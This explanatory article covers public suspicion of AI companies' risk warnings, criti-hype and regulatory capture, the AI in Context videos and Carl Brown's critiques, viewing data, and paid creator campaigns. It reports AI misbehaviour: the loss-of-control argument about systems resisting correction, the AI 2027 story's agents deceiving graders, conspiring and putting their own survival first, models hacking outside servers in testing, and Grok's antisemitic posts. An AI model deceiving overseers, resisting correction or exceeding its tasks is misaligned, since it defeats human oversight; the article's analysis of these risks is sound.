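# Public views of AI risk and AI companies: viral media, cynical comments and support for regulation

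## AI companies, AI risk and the charge of self-interest

AI risk is the range of possible harms from artificial intelligence, from lost jobs to human extinction. Since 2023, several heads of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have warned that their own technology could cause a catastrophe. Many people who hear these warnings doubt the executives' motives. They say talk of danger makes a product sound powerful, attracts investors, or helps large firms get rules that suit them. Much of this argument takes place in videos, social media posts and the comments beneath them. Commentators often fail to distinguish how widely the public shares this suspicion from whether it makes people more or less willing to regulate AI.

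### The companies and their leaders

Most of the argument concerns five companies. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, which brought AI chatbots to a mass audience in late 2022. Sam Altman is its chief executive and Greg Brockman its president. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Dario Amodei runs it, and his sister Daniela Amodei is its president. Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Mark Zuckerberg's Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also develops AI models, the trained programs at the core of AI systems. Elon Musk founded xAI, which has since merged with his rocket company, SpaceX.

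These people are all rich, but their fortunes differ greatly in size and in how much they depend on AI. Musk's fortune stood above $1 trillion in early October 2026, according to *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again* (Burleigh, 2026). Brockman has about $25.5 billion, most of it in OpenAI shares, according to *The richest person in San Francisco doesn’t work at Anthropic* (La Vie Zine, 2026), a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle analysis. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion. The listing left each of its seven founders with more than $20 billion, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026), and by one estimate it made nearly all of the company's roughly 5,300 employees millionaires on paper.

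Altman, unusually, owns no OpenAI shares and has historically taken a salary of about $76,000, as Fore (2026) noted in *Sam Altman reveals the investing advice billionaire Peter Thiel gave him*. His $3.3 billion comes from other investments; he and his funds hold stakes in some 400 companies. So the simplest accusation, that he talks up danger to raise the value of his OpenAI shares, is wrong. He could still gain in other ways, since running the best-known AI company may help his other investments. The gains of technology billionaires as a group give the public more reason to suspect self-interest than any one person's finances. 杨 (2026), in *今年只有科技富豪在赚钱* ("Only tech tycoons are making money this year"), cited Bloomberg figures showing that the hundred or so technology billionaires among the world's 500 richest people gained $845 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while the rest of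 the 500 lost a combined $62 billion.

Anthropic explains its warnings about the technology it sells by saying that powerful AI will arrive whoever builds it, so developers who worry about safety should be at the front. Its founders left OpenAI because they wanted a company that put safety first. On the day of the listing, Amodei called the conflict between safety and progress one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company". He compared Anthropic to a driver who could do 200 miles an hour but chooses 90, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). A firm that thinks this way also has a reason to ask for regulation, because its rivals will overtake it if it slows down alone.

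AI companies also have commercial and legal reasons to warn about risk. A reputation for caution helps a laboratory hire researchers who care about safety, and it may make regulators more lenient. A warning can also serve as advertising. US securities law requires listed companies to disclose material risks to investors. An executive can have several of these reasons and may not know which matters most.

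### Everyday harms, misuse and loss of control

Everyday harms are those caused by AI in ordinary use, such as job losses, false information, invasions of privacy, and biased decisions about who gets a loan or an interview. These are the harms that critics of AI companies most often say deserve more attention.

Misuse means deliberately using AI to hurt others. In 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, very likely from a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its AI in a cyberattack on about 30 companies and government agencies (ABC News, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). The graver fear is of biological weapons. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a philosophical study, explains that AI could help experts design deadlier pathogens and give many more people the knowledge to do so. It cites an experiment in which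 researchers got an AI system for designing medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual argument for this risk. People are bad at specifying exactly what they want, like King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. Whatever goal a system ends up with, intermediate aims such as staying switched on and acquiring resources help it achieve that goal, so it has a reason to resist when its makers notice that the goal is wrong and try to correct it. If it has meanwhile become far more capable than they are, perhaps by improving its own design, it succeeds in resisting. Critics dispute several of these steps, especially the last.

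Mild versions of the problem have already occurred. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, and days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. According to ABC News, some observers noted that people had disabled some of the guardrails in these cases. Nobody lost control for long, but the models went beyond their assigned tasks.

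Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. It overlaps with the last two categories, since an engineered plague could in principle kill as many people as a rogue AI. Someone who calls a company's warnings overblown may mean the warnings about plagues, those about rogue AI or both, and the evidence for each is different.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

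The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. The statement says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center wanted to make such worries easier to voice and to show how many prominent people shared them. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were among them.

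Two months earlier, Musk and many others had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development. The heads of the major AI companies did not sign that letter, and the sentence they later signed asked for much less. It did not call for a pause or a law, and it did not commit any company to do anything differently.

On the day the statement was released, the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz called the Center's funding opaque and speculated that the campaign might be linked to AI executives' calls for regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). Two weeks earlier, Altman had testified before a Senate committee and proposed an agency to license the most powerful models. The newspaper recalled that Facebook and other social media companies had also asked for regulation and then got a say in the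 laws that legislators wrote. It also quoted its columnist Brian Merchant, who had already argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI was good marketing for an executive like Altman.

In June, Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and prominent critic of the industry, called the extinction story a diversion by the same people who were investing large sums in AI companies. An editorial in the journal Nature the same month argued that doomsday talk encouraged investment, weakened calls for regulation and let a small group of executives dominate the discussion.

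These objections are less consistent than they seem. Kantrowitz suspected the companies of wanting regulation, while the Nature editorial argued that their warnings made regulation less likely. Both could be true if the companies wanted rules for distant dangers but not for present ones, but that more specific accusation needs its own evidence. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the pause letter, later tested each premise of the charge of distraction and found the charge largely unsupported.

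The list of signatories also counts against the charge. Those who signed the Center for AI Safety's statement included the climate writer Bill McKibben, the climate scientist Alan Robock and the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, none of whom had an AI model to promote. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) pointed out that Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, did not sign. Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, dismissed much of the talk as speculation. Meta was also building AI, so if a stake in the industry discredits people who raise the alarm, it equally discredits people who play it down.

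### Criti-hype, regulatory capture and costly signals

The marketing charge is sometimes called "criti-hype", a term older than ChatGPT. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined it in a February 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, for criticism or warnings that repeat, and so spread, a company's inflated claims about its technology. Vinsel was writing about critics. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* gives an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. In it, Meta tells investors that its advertising is extraordinarily good at making people buy things, and a critic who denounces Meta's power over minds repeats the sales pitch in a disapproving tone. Others later extended the term to warnings by the companies themselves, as in *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode from the news outlet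 Vice.

The definition includes the word "inflated", so calling a warning criti-hype means claiming that the technology cannot do what the warning describes. Pointing out who profits from the warning cannot establish that claim about the technology, just as the profits of smoke alarm sellers don't show that houses are safe from fire.

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. A firm worth a trillion dollars can easily afford a licence that costs $10 million in tests and paperwork, and may welcome it because it would shut out start-ups. But a firm that sincerely feared the technology would also ask for rules, so observers can infer very little about a company's motives from the request alone. They can learn more from who drafted the text, which firms it burdens most, and whether the company still supports the bill once it contains something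 the company dislikes.

A costly signal is a statement or act that harms whoever makes it and is therefore some evidence of sincerity. If half of all sincere executives would take a certain step and only one in twenty insincere executives would, an observer who sees the step should multiply the odds of sincerity by ten. If both kinds would take it equally often, the observer learns nothing. Signing the 2023 statement did a chief executive very little harm. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who also signed it, had given up his post at Google earlier that year so that he could speak freely. At the Nasdaq, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make sure that Anthropic's systems are safe. The promise becomes a costly signal if the company holds back a model that would have earned it money. Because sincere people are often wrong, even that would only be evidence that Amodei believes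 the warnings, not that they are correct.

### Scepticism, distrust and cynicism

People who doubt a company's warning may be sceptical, distrustful or cynical. Scepticism is withholding belief until there is enough evidence, and changing one's mind when it comes. Distrust is expecting that a person or institution will not act in one's interest. Cynicism is assuming that selfish motives lie behind whatever someone says or does, regardless of the evidence.

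Suppose a company announces that its newest model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. It delays the release by three months and asks Congress to require outside testing. A sceptic, a distrustful reader and a cynic all see the announcement, and a friend asks each what would change their mind.

The sceptic wants a trial in which biologists with no tie to the company compare amateurs who have the model with amateurs who have only a search engine. She will accept the warning if the model makes a large difference and dismiss it if it makes none.

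The distrustful reader may already believe in the virus, but he doubts that the company will deal with it properly when money is at stake. He would want an outside body with the power to stop a release, and then some years in which the company kept its promises when doing so cost it money.

The cynic can't name anything an AI company could do to show that its concern about risk is sincere. If outsiders run a trial of the company's model, the cynic assumes the company picked them. If the company delays the release, the cynic calls it publicity, and if it supports a new law, the cynic says it wants to crush smaller rivals. The cynic would also have blamed greed if the company had released the model at once and fought the law.

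The three attitudes could also have different political effects. Someone who expects companies to behave badly has good reason to want laws to restrain them, so distrust might well raise support for regulation. A cynic may expect the same of legislators, conclude that the companies will write the rules anyway, and give up on regulation. Both effects are plausible, and only data can show how common each is.

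### What comments, polls and experiments can show

All three readers might type "they just want your money" under a video, which makes the comment hard to interpret. Comments come from people who chose to watch and then to write, and the platform decides which ones appear at the top. They are good evidence of which arguments are circulating and what a particular audience applauds, but most viewers write nothing, so they are poor evidence of what the public thinks. Pollsters ask the same questions of a sample they select or weight to resemble a whole population, so they can estimate how many adults distrust AI companies or want stricter laws. Poll results vary with the wording of the questions and cannot by themselves explain why people hold these views. If people who distrust the companies also favour regulation, the distrust may have led to the support, or something else, such as a dislike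 of big business, may have caused both. An experiment can separate these possibilities. Researchers randomly assign people to read a warning, a cynical comment or something unrelated, then ask them all the same questions. Since only chance decided who read what, a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce must come from the text. Experiments are less realistic, though, because participants read what researchers give them, usually once, and often answer a few minutes later. If ten thousand people like a comment that calls an AI warning a marketing stunt, the likes show that it pleased that many viewers. A poll could estimate what share of the country agrees with it, but finding out whether reading it changes anyone's mind would take an experiment.

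## Three video essays about AI and what their viewers wrote

A video essay is a long scripted video in which one presenter argues a case or tells a story. In 2025 the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, launched AI in Context, a YouTube channel of video essays presented by Aric Floyd, a former actor. The channel's first video tells the story of a fictional AI company in a race that ends in human extinction. Its second reconstructs the day Elon Musk's chatbot began praising Hitler. Late that year Carl Brown, a software developer with his own channel, began attacking popular science channels for giving similar warnings. Both men distrust AI companies, but Floyd fears that the companies will lose control of what they are building, while Brown thinks that talk of losing control serves the companies' interests.

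### An invented company in a race with China

*We're not ready for superintelligence* (Floyd, 2025) retold a scenario called AI 2027. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had published the scenario with colleagues in April 2025, three months before the video. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast, when Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing shares worth millions of dollars by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Because he risked so much money, his refusal was a much stronger sign of sincerity than signing a one-sentence statement.

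The scenario's writers invented the company in the story, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one. In Coconote's transcript of the video, Floyd introduces it as a "fictional composite of the leading AI companies". OpenBrain builds a series of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The main job of an early one, Agent-1, is to speed up AI research, so each generation helps to build the next. OpenBrain keeps its best models for internal use and sells cheaper versions, which put people out of work. Chinese spies steal Agent-2. Agent-3 learns to deceive the people who grade its work. As it gets better at hiding its lies, the safety team sees fewer of them and wrongly concludes that it is becoming more honest.

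Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research and has goals of its own. Staff find evidence that it is working against them, a whistleblower tells the public, and a small committee has to decide whether to stop using it. The members who want to continue argue that the evidence is inconclusive and that China is close behind. Video Highlight's *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, a summary of the video, gives the vote as six to four for continuing. Quick fixes fail, and Agent-4 designs a successor that puts its own survival first. The American and Chinese AIs then make a secret pact, and the resulting system wipes out humanity without malice, because people are in its way. Floyd also describes a second ending, in which the committee votes to slow down, humanity prospers, and fewer than a dozen people control most of the world's resources.

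OpenBrain makes money, and the stock market booms as jobs disappear, but the committee votes the way it does because it fears coming second to China. Floyd conveys this mainly through his choice of characters. A composite company has no real chief executive for viewers to hate, and the AI system kills without malice. Floyd doesn't accuse anyone in the title either, since its "we" includes the audience as well as the companies. A viewer could conclude that decent people in OpenBrain's position would have voted the same way, which is an argument for rules that bind every company at once. Floyd draws roughly that conclusion near the end, when he says that companies should not be free to build superhuman AI until they can make it safe and democratically accountable.

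The video had 8.9 million views by December 2025 and later passed 10 million. The team had expected its first release to get between 15,000 and 50,000. Its members think the subject explains much of the video's success. A BBC World Service video about the same scenario was also unusually successful, and another YouTuber's video about it did about eight times as well as her average. They also credit the story, which makes people want to know how it ends, and the director, who came from film and made it look like cinema. An email to 500,000 newsletter subscribers brought in the first viewers. The team then kept testing titles and thumbnails against each other, which it considers crucial. People also shared the video in group chats, and about 4% of its traffic came from outside YouTube, compared with 1.1% for the channel's second video.

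The team, which had made two videos, admits that these explanations are guesses. The share of people who clicked when YouTube offered them the video rose over time, which suggests that it appealed beyond existing supporters. The strangers YouTube chose were keener on it than the first wave of viewers, many of whom came from the newsletter. But none of the team's explanations concerns what viewers thought of AI companies. Viewers who distrust AI executives and viewers who admire them could both have kept watching for the plot.

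### Musk as the man who used to warn

Messinger and Floyd (2025) announced the channel's second video in *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi* on 2 October 2025. The video is about Grok, a chatbot from Musk's company xAI that can post publicly on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, Grok spent hours posting antisemitic content and sexual threats, and called itself MechaHitler.

80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, a video transcript, describes what happened to Grok. AI companies steer their chatbots partly through a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives with each user's message. Changing these instructions is quicker and cheaper than retraining the model. xAI had spent months adjusting them to make Grok less left-wing, and the attempts kept backfiring. At about 11 p.m. California time on 7 July, an engineer mistakenly added a discarded set of instructions to the live system,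 including one to be "maximally based", internet slang for being unafraid to offend. Users found that they could bait Grok into saying almost anything, and they spread screenshots of the worst replies. Grok may then have found these when it searched X for current posts, which would have strengthened the new persona. xAI switched off Grok's text replies after about 16 hours.

Floyd says Musk is driven by grudges against rivals and a desire to win and to beat what Musk calls the woke mind virus. One chapter, "The Musk algorithm", is named after Musk's five-step method of questioning every requirement and deleting every unnecessary step. Floyd connects that method to xAI's safety record. At the time of the meltdown, the company had published no safety research, and Floyd could find only two people there working on safety full-time. Floyd addresses money mostly through a guest, the New York Times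 journalist Kevin Roose, who says that with billions or trillions of dollars at stake, companies have become more likely to release a risky model and deal with safety later.

The editing makes the harshest case against Musk by using his own words. In the opening minutes, Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%. After Floyd speaks, Musk promises that xAI will be the fastest-moving company in the field. The video then shows a 2014 clip of Musk comparing building AI to "summoning the demon". Later, Floyd describes the years when Musk gave $10 million to AI safety research, lost a friend over an argument about the danger and used a private meeting with President Obama to ask for regulation. Floyd calls this the most tragic part of the story. He thinks Musk still believes in the risk but builds AI anyway, because people don't have to be consistent.

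Floyd accuses Musk of believing his own warnings about AI and racing ahead anyway, whereas critics more commonly accuse AI executives of not believing their warnings. Floyd's charge is worse in one way, since it leaves no innocent explanation for the haste. But he says that nobody intended Grok to become a neo-Nazi, and that it "just happened" because developers grow these systems through training and can't predict what they will do. A few days later, people discovered that Grok was looking up Musk's opinions before answering contested questions, and many assumed Musk had ordered it. Floyd calls that suspicion reasonable, given xAI's earlier tampering, but says the evidence suggests that the developers hadn't expected this behavior either.

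The promotional writing was less restrained than the script. The announcement had Musk's name in its title, and 80,000 Hours' *Our videos* advertises the film with Musk's remark that one could measure AI safety by the "meantime to Hitler". 80,000 Hours' newsletter *If we can’t control MechaHitler, how will we steer AGI?* (2025) took a more general line. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Roughly the last third of the film covers the rest of the industry, though someone who saw only the headlines might have expected an attack on Musk alone. The film includes a clip in which Sam Altman, asked for a decision that was good for the world but bad for winning, answers that OpenAI hadn't yet put a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT.

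### Science channels and the charge of propaganda

Hank Green, one of the best-known science presenters on YouTube, told his followers to watch the Grok video twice so that the platform would show it to everyone. A few weeks later, Carl Brown criticized Green in a video essay, *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI. Here are the receipts*. It was a reply to "We've Lost Control of AI", an episode of the channel SciShow that Green had presented and the campaign group ControlAI had sponsored. Brown then broadened his criticism in *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*, which he released after 21 November 2025, the date of a news story it cites.

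Brown runs the channel Internet of Bugs. freeCodeCamp, which teaches programming, introduced him on its podcast as a developer with more than 37 years at Amazon, IBM, Sun Microsystems and start-ups. Brown says he tries to explain the reality of AI to people "inundated by Hype". His audience is much smaller than Floyd's. An earlier video attacking AI "doomers", from October (Internet of Bugs, 2025), had about 36,000 views when the channel had 86,300 subscribers.

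Brown asks whether SciShow, Kurzgesagt and Kyle Hill, all popular educational channels, act as the public relations arm of the AI industry. He says they repeat three falsehoods: that AI could kill everyone, that nobody can stop or regulate it, and that it is unlike any earlier technology. He argues that the heads of big technology companies would rather have people worry about a science-fiction apocalypse than about disinformation, mass unemployment and human rights violations, which the companies might have to answer for today. Critics made the same charge of distraction against the extinction statement in 2023, but Brown directs it at people who have no AI model to sell.

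Brown's methods are the opposite of Floyd's. In his title, he tells viewers that people they like have misled them. He calls the first chapter "YouTubers Shilling for the AI Apocalypse", promises in a later one to teach viewers "How to spot AI propaganda", and arranges the falsehoods so that their initials help to spell LIES. The chapter times suggest that his argument is more careful than these labels, since he spends almost nine minutes on whether the three claims are true and about six on who is behind them. He seems to know that exposing a sponsor doesn't settle whether a warning is true.

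The word "greed" came from a viewer who reduced Brown's twenty-minute argument to a motive when reposting the video to a forum. The viewer added to the title that there would be no Skynet, the murderous computer system of the Terminator films, but that "Human Greed" would do far worse damage. The post's thumbnail was *The Conjurer*, Hieronymus Bosch's painting of a crowd absorbed in a magic trick while a thief takes a spectator's purse. Brown's own title and description mention hype, propaganda and misplaced fear, but not greed.

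### What the viewing figures can tell

The makers of the first two videos published their statistics in late December 2025. (Their table says the figures are from December 2024, before either video existed, and must mean 2025.)

| | We're Not Ready for Superintelligence | MechaHitler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Likes | 363,413 | 156,203 |
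| Comments | 35,000 | 14,500 |
| Minutes watched per view | about 9 | about 9 |
| Views per like | about 24 | about 17 |
| Views per comment | about 250 | about 190 |

The last three rows can be calculated from the others. For the first video, 1.4 million hours divided by 8.9 million views is a little over nine minutes per view. This is close to the team's separate report that the average view covered 29% of the video, or about ten of its roughly 35 minutes.

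Nine minutes in, Floyd has reached China's decision to join the race. Agent-3 doesn't start deceiving anyone until 12:08, the committee chapter begins at 17:53, and at 26:30 Floyd steps out of the story to discuss how likely it is. The average view ended well before the scene that shows why OpenBrain's leaders do what they do. The average would be the same if 29% of viewers had watched to the end and everyone else had left at once. But most of the 8.9 million views can't have covered the whole argument, and anyone who cites the total as the number of people who heard it is overcounting by a wide margin. The total may also include repeat views by the same person.

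A viewer can like a video and still think its forecast is nonsense. The team says that 97.3% of those who rated the first video liked it, which implies about 10,000 dislikes. That is a very good score, but it comes from the 4% of views that led to a rating, and it doesn't show what people liked. Among the comments the team picked out for praise, one viewer admired the lighting in a shot of the Earth on a table and another found Floyd's voice moving. Some viewers guessed that Floyd was AI-generated because he seemed too perfect.

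The comments come from an even smaller group. One comment per 250 views is 0.4%, and since some people write several, the share of viewers who commented is probably lower. Commenters also aren't typical, because people with strong feelings write more. Suppose one viewer in ten believes that AI companies talk about danger only to make money, and that these viewers are nine times as likely to comment as everyone else. They would then write half of all the comments, and someone reading them would conclude that the audience was evenly split, when nine-tenths of it didn't hold that view. Comments can also understate a suspicion, if people who share it see that others have already voiced it and don't bother to write.

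A proper content study would remove some of these problems. Researchers would draw comments at random from all 35,000 instead of using the ones YouTube ranks highest. Two people working separately would then record whether each comment mentions an AI company, which motive it gives the company, and whether the writer is attacking the company or the video. With 400 comments, the percentages would be accurate to within about five points, but they would still describe only the people who comment. The videos' makers say they have no good data on who is watching or on whether the videos change what anyone does.

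### What viewers objected to

The team listed the main complaints under each video without counting them. Viewers of the first said that it was too speculative, spread fear and set the United States against China, and that its makers believed too many of the claims made about AI. Some argued that language models are only "prediction tools" and could never become superintelligent. Viewers of the Grok video also complained of fearmongering. Some found it too soft on Musk, and one wondered whether the makers were being generous for legal reasons. Others found it too hard on him and called it political or "woke". Still others rejected Floyd's statement that nobody had intended Grok to behave as it did.

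All eight complaints are about the videos. Hostile comments under a film about AI companies are often not about the companies, so a researcher who used software to sort comments into positive and negative could easily count annoyance with Floyd as distrust of OpenAI. None of the four complaints about the first video accuses an AI developer of wanting money. The closest is that the video's makers believed too much about AI's abilities, which resembles the charge of criti-hype, but someone can think this without having any view of why companies exaggerate.

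Two of the complaints about the Grok video do concern motives. Viewers who thought it too soft, or who didn't accept that the meltdown was unintended, suspected xAI of something worse than carelessness. They had some grounds, since the video describes how xAI had earlier told Grok to suppress claims that Musk spread misinformation. They were more suspicious than the presenter, and Floyd's account evidently didn't change their minds.

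The complaints about Musk reassured the team. The comments seemed to them balanced between viewers who thought the video was too hard on him and viewers who thought it wasn't hard enough, and few people seemed angry. But criticism from both sides doesn't show that the video was fair. Musk has passionate admirers and enemies, and almost any film about him that reached 2.7 million views would annoy some of each, whether it was fair or badly slanted.

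Although Brown's subject is propaganda, only two of about twenty comments in one forum thread about his earlier SciShow video bring up the industry's reasons for saying what it says. The same person wrote both, and argued that the industry wants people to think nobody understands how AI works, in order to feed a "hype cycle". Nearly everyone else argued about the technology. The most popular comment, with 74 votes, was that language models can never reach AGI, just as a car can't reach space by spinning its wheels faster. Others disputed how quickly AI had advanced since 2005 and whether anyone can explain why a trained model produces a particular picture. One thread on a small forum proves little about YouTube, but it is a reason not to assume that people who watch a video accept the presenter's accusation.

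Elsewhere viewers did go after motives, and carried the suspicion further than Brown had. The forum user corbin praised Brown's second video, remarked that Brown was "too busy hunting" for whoever was paying the science channels, and then started looking into the backers of yet another YouTuber whom Brown had mentioned only briefly. (Some of these creators do take money from campaign groups, as do some on the other side.)

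### Whether such videos mislead

Friends of the project, as well as strangers, complained that AI 2027 is a story and not an argument. The team had chosen a story on purpose, because it thought viewers who had never heard of the channel would have little reason to trust a lecture on why AI might end humanity, but might still watch a good story. One reader of the launch announcement thought this was backwards, because an argument lays out its assumptions for listeners to check, while a string of specific predictions has to be taken on trust. The reader has a point, and the viewing figures strengthen it, because most of Floyd's discussion of doubts comes after the 26-minute mark. The makers partly conceded this. In early 2026 they said they had been "circling around" their central message, and they devoted their third film to a full argument, taken from the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone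 Dies*, that people could lose control of AI.

Other critics thought the forecast was wrong. *Superintelligence?*, an essay on a University of Texas computer science site, called the video "wildly speculative" and argued that limits on how much context a model can handle and diminishing returns from more computing power stood in the way of superintelligence. In 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means*, the makers had argued that even people who reject some of the scenario's claims should take it seriously. They pointed to Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts, several of which had come true, and to the dozens of war games behind the report. Below the video, they also linked to Kokotajlo's revised forecast, whose median had moved later, to 2028. AI has since advanced so fast that the objection that progress would plateau looks much weaker than it did in 2025. That progress alone doesn't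 settle whether a more capable AI would turn on its makers, as the scenario forecasts. The scenario's writers never thought disaster was certain. Rodriguez and Cox describe the writers' 2026 sequel, in which the United States and China agree to hold superintelligence back until 2040.

Brown argues that videos like these serve the AI industry's interests. *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025), an essay on fromjason.xyz, repeats this charge and adds one of regulatory capture. It argues that ControlAI wants Congress to license AI models, that licensing would eliminate the free, open models that compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Green was helping to bring this about. The essay quotes Brown as saying that ControlAI, which had once approached him about working together, feels to him like a "propaganda arm of the AI industry". That impression is hard to reconcile with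 what some of the videos ask for. Several of these companies are trying to build superintelligence, and the description under Floyd's first video invites viewers to sign a letter demanding a ban on it until it is demonstrably safe. The videos may still exaggerate what AI can do, and so unintentionally flatter the companies, but a plan to enrich those companies would be unlikely to start by asking the public to ban their main project.

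The most detailed dispute is about which experts Green should have quoted. He cited the 2023 extinction statement, and fromjason.xyz complained that he dropped the word "extinction" when he read it aloud. Brown objected that Green ignored the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a later appeal that warns of disinformation, mass unemployment and the manipulation of children, and said that many more Nobel laureates had signed it. The essay also says that the extinction statement didn't have multiple Nobel winners behind it. That is wrong, because Hinton and Demis Hassabis both signed it and both won Nobel Prizes in 2024, although Hassabis runs an AI company. Brown was right that Green left out a good deal that worries people about AI today, but the Red Lines text also supports much of Green's warning. It opens by saying that AI "could soon far surpass human capabilities", and the first danger it lists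 is engineered pandemics.

A commenter who disliked both Green and his comparison of AI with the atomic bomb still thought Brown had overreached. Brown had contrasted the few years between the discovery of nuclear fission and Hiroshima with the decades since the first neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI. The commenter thought this showed only that Brown disapproved of the comparison, and that leaving out part of a document was far from lying.

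People who fully share the first video's fears also criticized it. In the week of its release, one of them followed its links to the 80,000 Hours job board and found that three of the top five vacancies were at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A video about an AI company destroying the world was therefore leading viewers to jobs at the companies most likely to do so. A member of the job board's staff replied that it doesn't list jobs advancing what AI can do at the leading companies, and that it tries to pick posts where someone can really contribute to safety. The critics weren't satisfied. One called the industry "evil and reckless" and its safety jobs mostly a public relations exercise. Brown might say something similar, but this critic thought extinction was a serious possibility and wanted talented young people to boycott the companies for that reason.

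## Paid creators on both sides of the AI debate

ControlAI, which paid for the SciShow episode that Brown attacked, is a British nonprofit that wants governments to ban superintelligence. It is one of several groups that fear AI and pay creators with large audiences to talk about the danger. The AI industry's allies also pay creators, mostly to talk about jobs and China. Viewers of either kind of video may reasonably wonder whether the creator believes what they are saying.

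### What the safety groups pay for

ControlAI pays to reach other creators' audiences because its own is very small. The videos on its YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views combined in 2025 and early 2026, according to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a Washington Post story that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished. One video that ControlAI paid for on another channel got 1.6 million views. The SciShow episode got 1.8 million, about 225 times the total for ControlAI's own channel.

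The group published 14 such videos between December 2024 and January 2026, with creators who have more than 20 million subscribers combined, according to *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). Most subscribers don't watch any given video, so that figure is an upper limit on the audience. More than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States have also used ControlAI's online tools to send over 160,000 messages to legislators. This is the closest thing to a measured effect on either side of the debate, but the count includes people who used the tools without having seen a video.

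The Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter, started a grant programme in 2025. By April 2026 it had funded 30 projects through the programme, and it planned to spend $100,000 a month. The institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* lists work it might fund, including a TikTok account with daily AI news and a podcast series for general listeners. The institute especially wants creators who will post regularly about AI safety. Since September it has prioritised three topics: the industry's "race-to-replace", harmful incidents, and ways people could lose control of AI. A separate $250,000 grant, the institute's *AI Narrative Project* (2026), pays for storytellers to cover AI safety in the mass media.

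The institute has also spent $8 million on advertising in key states, including an ad with a mother's account of her child's suicide, according to Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is making us anxious about AI", 2026), a polemic against both camps. People First, the public relations firm recruiting creators for the campaign, asks for builders, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans.

The Frame Fellowship trains creators as well as paying them. According to an advertisement for the fellowship, it brought eleven people to San Francisco for eight weeks in early 2026, covered their flights, housing and meals, and gave them a stipend. In return, 60% of what they posted had to be about AI's effects on society, though the rule didn't dictate their conclusions. A fellow could meet it by making videos about automation at work that never mention extinction. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mainly about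 jobs.

The fellows made more than 260 pieces, with an estimated 7 million views, or about 27,000 each on average, according to Frame Fellowship's *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*. Afterwards, 60% of the fellows got funding or contracts from organisations such as ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. ControlAI was also a partner in the fellowship, according to a fellow's appeal for travel money on Manifund. A creator can therefore train and earn a living within a small circle of groups that share a view of AI. Frame Fellowship's *Meet the Fellows* describes several members of the second cohort, which ran from September to November, whose job was to publicise the work of particular safety organisations, making them more like press officers than independent presenters.

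### Build American AI and the lifestyle influencers

Build American AI is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). When Build American AI launched, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that the group would spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring. The group wants the federal government, not the states, to write the rules for AI.

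As a nonprofit, Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors. By the end of 2025, it had received $500,000 from the super PAC Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. The super PAC's money came from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the AI firm Perplexity, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife. It isn't publicly known whether AI companies or executives also gave to Build American AI directly. The nonprofit has since said that it holds $50 million in reserve, according to *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026). The contribution that Transformer traced equals 1% of that amount.

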